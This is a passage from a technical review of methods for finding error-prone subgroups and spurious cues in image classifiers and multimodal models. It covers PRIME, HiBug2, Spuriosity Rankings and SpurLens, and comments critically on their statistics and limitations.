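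Sometimes the tags point to a problem in the data rather than the model. For the class "cat", the hard groups have tags such as "zoo", "enclosure" and "bengal tiger". If these photographs show real tigers, the dataset's label is wrong and the classifier may have been correct not to predict "cat". PRIME counts such cases as model failures, so someone still has to check the images.

The researchers expect PRIME to work less well in specialised fields such as medicine until suitable taggers exist. For medical images, *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) instead draws on reports and metadata, which can supply attributes that a general tagger would miss, such as the patient's age group or the angle of a scan.

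### Failures that the data do not contain

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) raise the more basic objection that a tool that analyses a dataset can find only failures that occur in it. They planted 12 hidden faults, called trojans, in image classifiers. One made the network tend to label any picture containing a fork as a cicada. No dataset-based search would reveal this fault unless the data included pictures with forks. Casper and colleagues favour methods that construct new inputs to provoke errors, although those they tested also left much room for improvement.

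They did not test PRIME, but the argument applies even more strongly there because PRIME ignores any group with fewer than *s* images. With *s* = 30, it would miss a group of 20 photographs of cows on beaches even if the model got every one wrong. Lowering *s* would catch such groups but also produce more findings due to chance.

*HiBug2* predicts which combinations of tags absent from the validation images will be hard, either by substituting similar tags in known failure modes or by asking a language model. Classifiers' accuracy fell by up to 64.6% on the predicted groups.

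### Do such groups help people?

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether groups of errors lead people to correct conclusions. They showed 15 computing students sets of photographs chosen by DOMINO, by another clustering method called PlaneSpot, or at random from the model's errors. For each set, the students described in their own words where the model failed. The researchers then collected other photographs that fitted each description, and counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on these photographs was at least 20 points lower than on the class as a whole.

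By this standard, 73% of the descriptions based on DOMINO's clusters were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. Only the difference between DOMINO and random errors was statistically significant. DOMINO's clusters were therefore useful even though its automatic captions are often poor, which weakens the case for abandoning clusters altogether.

The study also found that students' descriptions were no more accurate when they fitted most of the photographs in a group. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs fitted a description, it was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions based on the two clustering methods. Johnson and colleagues suggest that clustering methods pick out the errors within a broader group that the model mostly handles well. For example, someone who sees ten giraffes behind fences that the model missed may conclude that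 fences are the problem, without seeing the hundred such giraffes that the model found.

PRIME avoids this problem because it computes accuracy over all images with the given tags, including those the model classified correctly. It also supplies the words, whereas in the study three students described each group, and all three agreed on only 25% of the groups. But Rezaei and colleagues did not test whether people draw correct conclusions from PRIME's tags.

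### Later methods

None of the later papers discussed here tests PRIME itself, but several test similar methods or replace its tags. *HiBug2* also begins with words, but it criticises image taggers because their tags vary too much between images to form coherent groups. It asks GPT for a fixed list of attributes, including background and overall image quality, and assigns every image a value for each. PRIME's results suggest that this criticism is too strong, at least for common animals, although a fixed list should reduce gaps in the tagging. *HiBug2* also searches combinations of these values 510 times faster than a simple exhaustive search, mainly because it never extends a combination that already matches too few images.

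Some failures can't be described by a list of tags. In *GH-ESD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied object detectors, which must locate each object as well as name it. One failure mode of these detectors was "a dumpster that looks like a truck", and the tags "dumpster" and "truck" would not convey that resemblance. Their method uses language models to propose sentences, then checks whether errors become more common as images fit a sentence better.

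The method produced 102 descriptions, of which 74% were relevant to a known failure mode, and together they covered 90% of the known failure modes. *HiBug2* produced 3,666 tag combinations, with 36% relevant and 71% coverage. The language model that judged relevance had also helped write the descriptions, so the method's lead over *HiBug2* may be somewhat inflated. The results of one version of the method also held up after a correction for testing many hypotheses, a step PRIME lacks.

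Starting with words does not always work better than clustering. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) compared DOMINO and *HiBug2* on datasets with known failure modes. For each failure mode, they took the discovered group that matched it best and measured precision at 10, the share of the group's top ten images that belong to that failure mode. For ordinary networks, DOMINO scored 0.53 on Waterbirds and *HiBug2* 0.25. The two were about equal on CelebA, at 0.61 and 0.60, and *HiBug2* led by 0.55 to 0.44 on a set of handwritten digits.

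These scores depend heavily on the set-up. Zhang and colleagues report 1.00 for DOMINO on Waterbirds. The difference may be partly because Konforti and colleagues replaced the dataset's usual validation images with images from its training set, where unusual combinations of bird and background are rarer.

Konforti and colleagues also object that PRIME and similar methods explain errors with words from an auxiliary model, so the explanations may have little to do with how the model under test reached its decision. PRIME's tags identify where accuracy is low, but they do not show that hanging or blackness causes the errors on apes.

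*CB-SLICE* instead works on networks that first predict a set of named concepts and then use only those predictions to choose a class. The researchers can change one predicted concept and see how this affects the final answer. On Waterbirds, such a network recognised about 80% of landbirds over water, so the background alone did not explain its errors. It tended to fail when it also wrongly predicted that the bird was medium-sized, which in this dataset usually indicates a waterbird.

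The method scored between 0.78 and 1.00 on the four datasets, but it requires reliable concept labels, including 112 bird-part attributes for Waterbirds. It also explains only concept-based networks. To explain an ordinary classifier, an engineer would have to train a separate concept-based network, whose errors might differ from the classifier's.

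## Ranking images by spurious cues, from classifiers to multimodal models, 2022 to 2026

*Data-Centric Debugging* and PRIME both depend on a model's errors. But a model that relies on a spurious cue, like the classifier that recognises cows by the grass, may make few errors. The Maryland group therefore also looked for likely cues first, then compared a model's accuracy with and without them. Moayeri led the main paper on this approach, *Spuriosity Rankings* (Moayeri, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which came out in December 2022 and appeared at NeurIPS in 2023.

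### Labelling features as core or spurious

The cues came from Salient ImageNet, the project in which people judged what the features of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 respond to. The network has 2,048 features, far too many to inspect for every class, so Singla and Feizi ranked them by importance:

importance of feature *j* for class *i* = (mean of *j* over the images the network assigns to *i*) × (weight of *j* in the score for *i*).

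A feature's importance to a class is its average contribution to the class score, which is its average value multiplied by its weight. A feature that averages 2 and has a weight of 0.3 adds 0.6. The researchers kept the five most important features for each class.

Five paid workers then judged whether each feature responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. They saw the same kinds of visualisation as in Barlow, based on the five images that activated the feature most, along with a definition and photographs of the class. The feature counted as core if most workers chose the main object, and as spurious if most chose either of the others. Each label applies to a feature for a particular class, so a feature that responds to flowers is core for "daisy" but spurious for "monarch butterfly".

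Some of these decisions were close. For the Alpine ibex, a mountain goat, three workers thought one feature responded to the mountain and two thought it responded to the animal, so the feature was labeled spurious.

Singla and Feizi began with 232 classes, in which workers judged 160 of 1,160 features spurious. To test a standard ResNet-50, they added noise to the regions that activated each feature. For the class "drake", noise on any of the spurious regions lowered accuracy by more than 40 points, while noise on any core region lowered it by less than five. *Spuriosity Rankings* and *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) then extended the project to all thousand classes. Of the 5,000 class-feature pairs, 630 were spurious, across 357 classes.

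### Sorting a class and measuring the gap

Noise produces unnatural images, and some models tolerate it better than others. *Spuriosity Rankings* instead compares real photographs that a dataset already contains. Let *S*(*c*) be the set of spurious features for class *c*, *r*ᵢ(*x*) the value of feature *i* for image *x*, and μᵢ and σᵢ the mean and standard deviation of that feature over the class. The spuriosity of the image is

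spuriosity(*x*, *c*) = mean over *i* in *S*(*c*) of (*r*ᵢ(*x*) − μᵢ) / σᵢ.

Dividing by the standard deviation prevents a feature with large values from dominating the score. If a class has two spurious features, and an image is two standard deviations above the mean on the first and one above on the second, its spuriosity is 1.5. For otters, whose common spurious cue is water, sorting images by spuriosity puts otters in water at one end and otters on land at the other.

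The spurious gap is the difference in accuracy between the two ends:

gap(*c*) = accuracy on the *k* images with the highest spuriosity − accuracy on the *k* images with the lowest.

Moayeri and colleagues used ten validation images from each end of the ranking. A model that recognised nine of the ten otters in water and six of the ten on land would have an accuracy gap of 30 percentage points.

They tested 89 models on the 357 classes with at least one spurious feature, and every model was less accurate on images without the cue, generally by 10 to 30 points. Adversarially trained networks did worse on these images than their accuracy on images with the cue would predict, which agrees with the noise tests on RIVAL10.

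### Class, model and training data

The gap depended more on the class than on the model, with 3.1 times as much variance across classes as across models. Between pairs of models, the per-class gaps had an average correlation of 0.69. Moayeri and colleagues concluded that a model's training data affects its biases far more than its training method does.

Both figures probably overstate the agreement somewhat. Every model was tested on the same 20 images per class, so a few unusually hard images at one end would shift the gap for all of them. The researchers found, though, that their results were stable when they changed the number of images.

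The comparison also varies the training method much more than the training data, because nearly all the models learned from ImageNet. The exception is CLIP, which trained on more data. When it classified images by matching them to class names, its gaps correlated least with those of other models, and it did better than expected on images without the cue. Much of this advantage disappeared after researchers trained a final layer for it on ImageNet. This drop supports the claim about data more directly than the correlation does, because the rest of the network stayed the same.

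In 15.7% of the classes, models did worse when the cue was present. For "car wheel", where the cue is the car's body, accuracy was 54.2 points lower on the images with the highest spuriosity, probably because a photograph of a whole car can also belong to one of ImageNet's car classes. In the five classes with the most negative gaps, 80% of the high-spuriosity images contained objects from several classes, compared with 8% of the low-spuriosity images. Errors in such cases may come from the labels rather than the model, and the ranking helps find these labels.

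### Retuning on images without the cue

The same ranking can also identify training images for fixing the models. Moayeri and colleagues took the 100 training images with the lowest spuriosity from each of the 357 classes and retuned only the final layer of five models on them. This takes minutes on one graphics processor. It reduced the gap by 10 to 20 points, to below five, and lowered overall validation accuracy by 1 to 3 points.

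The researchers stopped training as soon as the gap fell below five points, so the drop in accuracy is more informative than the final gap. The gap also closed partly because the retuned models did worse on images with the cue. The retuned models would therefore be slightly less accurate for someone whose photographs resemble ImageNet, but probably more accurate for someone who often photographs otters on land.

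Retuning on 100 random images per class left most of the gap in place. Retuning on 100 misclassified images narrowed it slightly more but substantially lowered overall accuracy, perhaps because many of those images had wrong labels. *Data-Centric Debugging* also starts from errors, but it adds the retrieved images to the whole training set, which may be why it avoided a similar drop in accuracy.

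The method's main limitation is its coverage. It found no spurious cue for 643 of ImageNet's thousand classes, but those classes may still have some, because workers saw only five features per class from a single network. It also requires people to label the features, although the researchers estimate that this takes only 30 to 40 seconds per class with a good interface. They suggested automating this by listing possible cues in words, sorting the images by each one with a model such as CLIP, and discarding any cue that produces no gap.

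### SpurLens

*SpurLens* develops this idea for multimodal language models. Parsa Hosseini and Sumit Nawathe led the work equally, with Moayeri as third author and Feizi as last. An earlier version appeared at a 2025 ICLR workshop. The 2026 version links to its reviews on OpenReview, as papers accepted by the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* do, but it doesn't name a journal.

For a given object, the method works as follows:

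1. GPT-4 proposes 32 things that often appear in pictures of the object. Further questions to GPT-4 remove parts of the object, synonyms, and things that are hard to detect, such as sunlight.
2. OWLv2, a detector that can look for any object named in words, searches every image for each proposed cue. An image's score is the detector's highest confidence that the cue is present, or zero if it finds nothing.
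3. For each cue, the method takes the 50 or 100 images with the highest scores and the same number with the lowest.
4. The model under test answers three versions of the question "Is there a fire hydrant in the image?" with yes or no, and the method averages the answers.
5. The method computes the gap for each cue and reports the cue with the largest.

There are two kinds of gap. The recognition gap uses only images that contain the object, and the hallucination gap uses only images that do not:

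recognition gap = P(yes | object, cue) − P(yes | object, no cue)

hallucination gap = P(yes | no object, cue) − P(yes | no object, no cue)

Here P(yes | …) is the share of "yes" answers for that kind of image, and a hallucination is a "yes" answer when the object is absent.

Llama-3.2, a model from Meta, recognised 96% of fire hydrants in street scenes but only 83% in unusual places such as a warehouse. When there was no hydrant, it wrongly reported a hydrant seven times as often in street scenes as in random images.

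The researchers tested five models on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and on 100 ImageNet classes. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers with and without the strongest cue, averaged over objects.

| Model | COCO, object present: cue / no cue | COCO, object absent: cue / no cue | ImageNet, object absent: cue / no cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3 / 80.1 | 13.5 / 1.8 | 12.1 / 0.5 |
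| Qwen-3.5-9B | 96.9 / 86.4 | 6.8 / 0.3 | 18.8 / 1.9 |
| Llama-3.2 | 95.0 / 80.0 | 18.1 / 3.8 | 9.0 / 0.5 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 95.6 / 79.6 | 21.8 / 2.7 | 18.4 / 1.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0 / 67.6 | 11.2 / 1.4 | 5.2 / 0.2 |

GPT-4o-mini's recognition on COCO fell by 20.4 points without the cue. The researchers highlight a 26-fold rise in its hallucinations, from 0.2% to 5.2% on ImageNet. The rise on COCO was eightfold.

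Qwen-3.5-9B, from early 2026, is the newest of the five. Its recognition gap was smaller than Qwen2-VL's on COCO (10.5 points against 15.2) but larger on the ImageNet classes (13.8 against 6.7). The researchers warn against using these figures to compare models, since the method looks for strong cues but may not find the strongest one for each model.

They also tested a model from OpenAI's GPT-5 series on the 15 classes of Hard ImageNet. Its gap was 22.7 points for gymnastic horizontal bars, where the cue was a foam pit, and 13.3 points for dog sleds, where the cue was snow. None of these models was among the strongest available by late 2026, so the effect may be larger or smaller in current systems.

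### The largest of many gaps

Some cues, like some of PRIME's tag sets, will stand out by chance, so reporting only the largest gap exaggerates the effect. To estimate by how much, the researchers put the images in random order 16 times and kept the largest recognition gap. They repeated this 16 times and averaged the results.

On COCO, this random baseline ranged from 8.4 to 10.6 points for the four models they tested, while the gaps from *SpurLens* ranged from 14.8 to 20.4. The cues therefore matter, but chance could account for roughly half of the reported gap. On Hard ImageNet, Qwen2-VL's gap was 5.9 points against a baseline of 5.3, which is little evidence of any effect. The baseline does not cover Qwen-3.5-9B.

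It may also be slightly too low. If gaps due to chance follow a bell curve, the largest of 32 independent gaps is on average about 17% bigger than the largest of 16. The effect depends on how many of the 32 proposed cues pass the filters and how much those cues overlap.

The researchers also argue that *SpurLens* is more effective than Hard ImageNet's original, human-labelled ranking because it finds larger gaps. For GPT-4o-mini, the gap was 12.6 points with *SpurLens* and 6.3 with the original ranking. But the random baseline, which picks the best of 16 random rankings, gave a gap of 9.1, so even meaningless rankings beat the original when the best one was selected. A fairer test would choose the cue using half of the images and measure its gap on the other half, much as *Data-Centric Debugging* separates its seed and held-out sets.

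There is no random baseline for hallucinations, where chance can greatly affect ratios. If a model reported an absent object in one of every 300 images, regardless of what the images showed, there would be a 93% chance that at least one of 16 random sets of 50 images contained such an error. The error rate in that set would be at least 2%, six times the true rate.

A test that did not select the largest gap gives better evidence. The researchers used the photographs from *Spurious Features Everywhere*, which contain a known cue but not the object. GPT-4o-mini reported the object in 3.2% of them, compared with 0.3% of random ImageNet images. For the other three models, the rate was about five to nine times as high with the cue as without it. Qwen2-VL also hallucinated without a leading question. When asked only to describe COCO images, it mentioned the absent object in 8.8% of those with the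 strongest cue and 1.4% of those without it.

### Errors in the detector and the labels

People checked the detector's results for 45 randomly chosen classes, using the ten images ranked highest for a cue and the ten ranked lowest. In 93% of cases on COCO and 90% on ImageNet, they agreed with the detector about whether the cue was present. In a second check, the researchers replaced the detector's results with human labels for 20 object-cue pairs, and the recognition gaps hardly changed (correlation 0.988).

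These checks show that the method can find the cue, but images with and without the cue may differ in other ways. GPT-4o-mini's largest gap on COCO was 67.2 points, between keyboards with and without a wrist rest. A photograph that shows a wrist rest is probably a close view of a desk, with the keyboard large and easy to see. The ranking does not account for the object's size, so some of the gap may come from keyboards that are small or partly hidden in the images without a wrist rest.

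Hallucination tests avoid this problem because the object is absent, but they depend on complete labels. The researchers excluded three COCO classes, including keyboards, because many images contained the object without a label for it. ImageNet usually gives each image one label, but *Spuriosity Rankings* cites evidence that 14% of its validation images contain objects from several classes. Some apparent hallucinations on ImageNet may therefore be correct answers.

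Two older tests gave contrasting results for Qwen2-VL. Ordinary classifiers trained on CelebA often recognise fewer than half of blond men as blond, because most blond people in the dataset are women. Qwen2-VL recognised over 96% of them without training on the dataset. On Waterbirds, it answered correctly for 96% of landbirds on land but only 64% of those over water.

### Prompting does not remove the effect

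The researchers tried five prompt changes on three of the open models: taking a majority vote over several wordings, asking for a description of the image first, warning about misleading backgrounds, listing possible cues, and naming the strongest cue. None of them removed the gap. Telling Llama-3.2 the strongest cue for each class reduced its average recognition gap only from 10.4 to 9.6 points, even though the cues came from the same images used in the test.

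Some prompts reduced one kind of error but increased another. First asking LLaVA for a description lowered its hallucination rate on images with the cue from 12.5% to 5.6%, but also lowered its recognition rate for objects without their cue from 85.2% to 72.0%. The warning about backgrounds raised its recognition rate but nearly doubled its hallucination rate, to 24.6%.

The problem may arise in the vision encoder, which processes the image before the language model receives it. To test this, the researchers trained a simple classifier for each Hard ImageNet class on embeddings from Qwen2-VL's encoder. The classifiers' average gap was similar to that of the whole model, which shows that the encoder alone can produce such a bias. However, the two sets of gaps had a correlation of only 0.25 across classes, so the encoder is unlikely to explain the whole effect, and retraining it might not be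 enough to remove the bias.

### From cues to skills

During an internship at Microsoft Research, Moayeri also studied differences that average accuracy hides by grouping benchmark questions by the skills they require. In *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models* (Moayeri, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024), presented at ICLR in 2025, GPT-4o wrote a step-by-step solution to each of 46,000 questions from 12 benchmarks and named the skill used in each step. Other models judged 94.1% of a sample of these skills relevant, and people judged 95.7% of a smaller sample relevant. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had overall accuracies within 0.4 points of each other, but Gemini was 18 points more accurate than the average of the other two at computing molar mass and 19 points less accurate at applying constitutional law. With hundreds of skills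 to compare, the most extreme differences may again be partly due to chance, so the researchers also tested whether the results could predict which model would do best on a new question. Sending each question to the model with the best record on the relevant skills, with that question left out of the record, raised accuracy by about 3 points.
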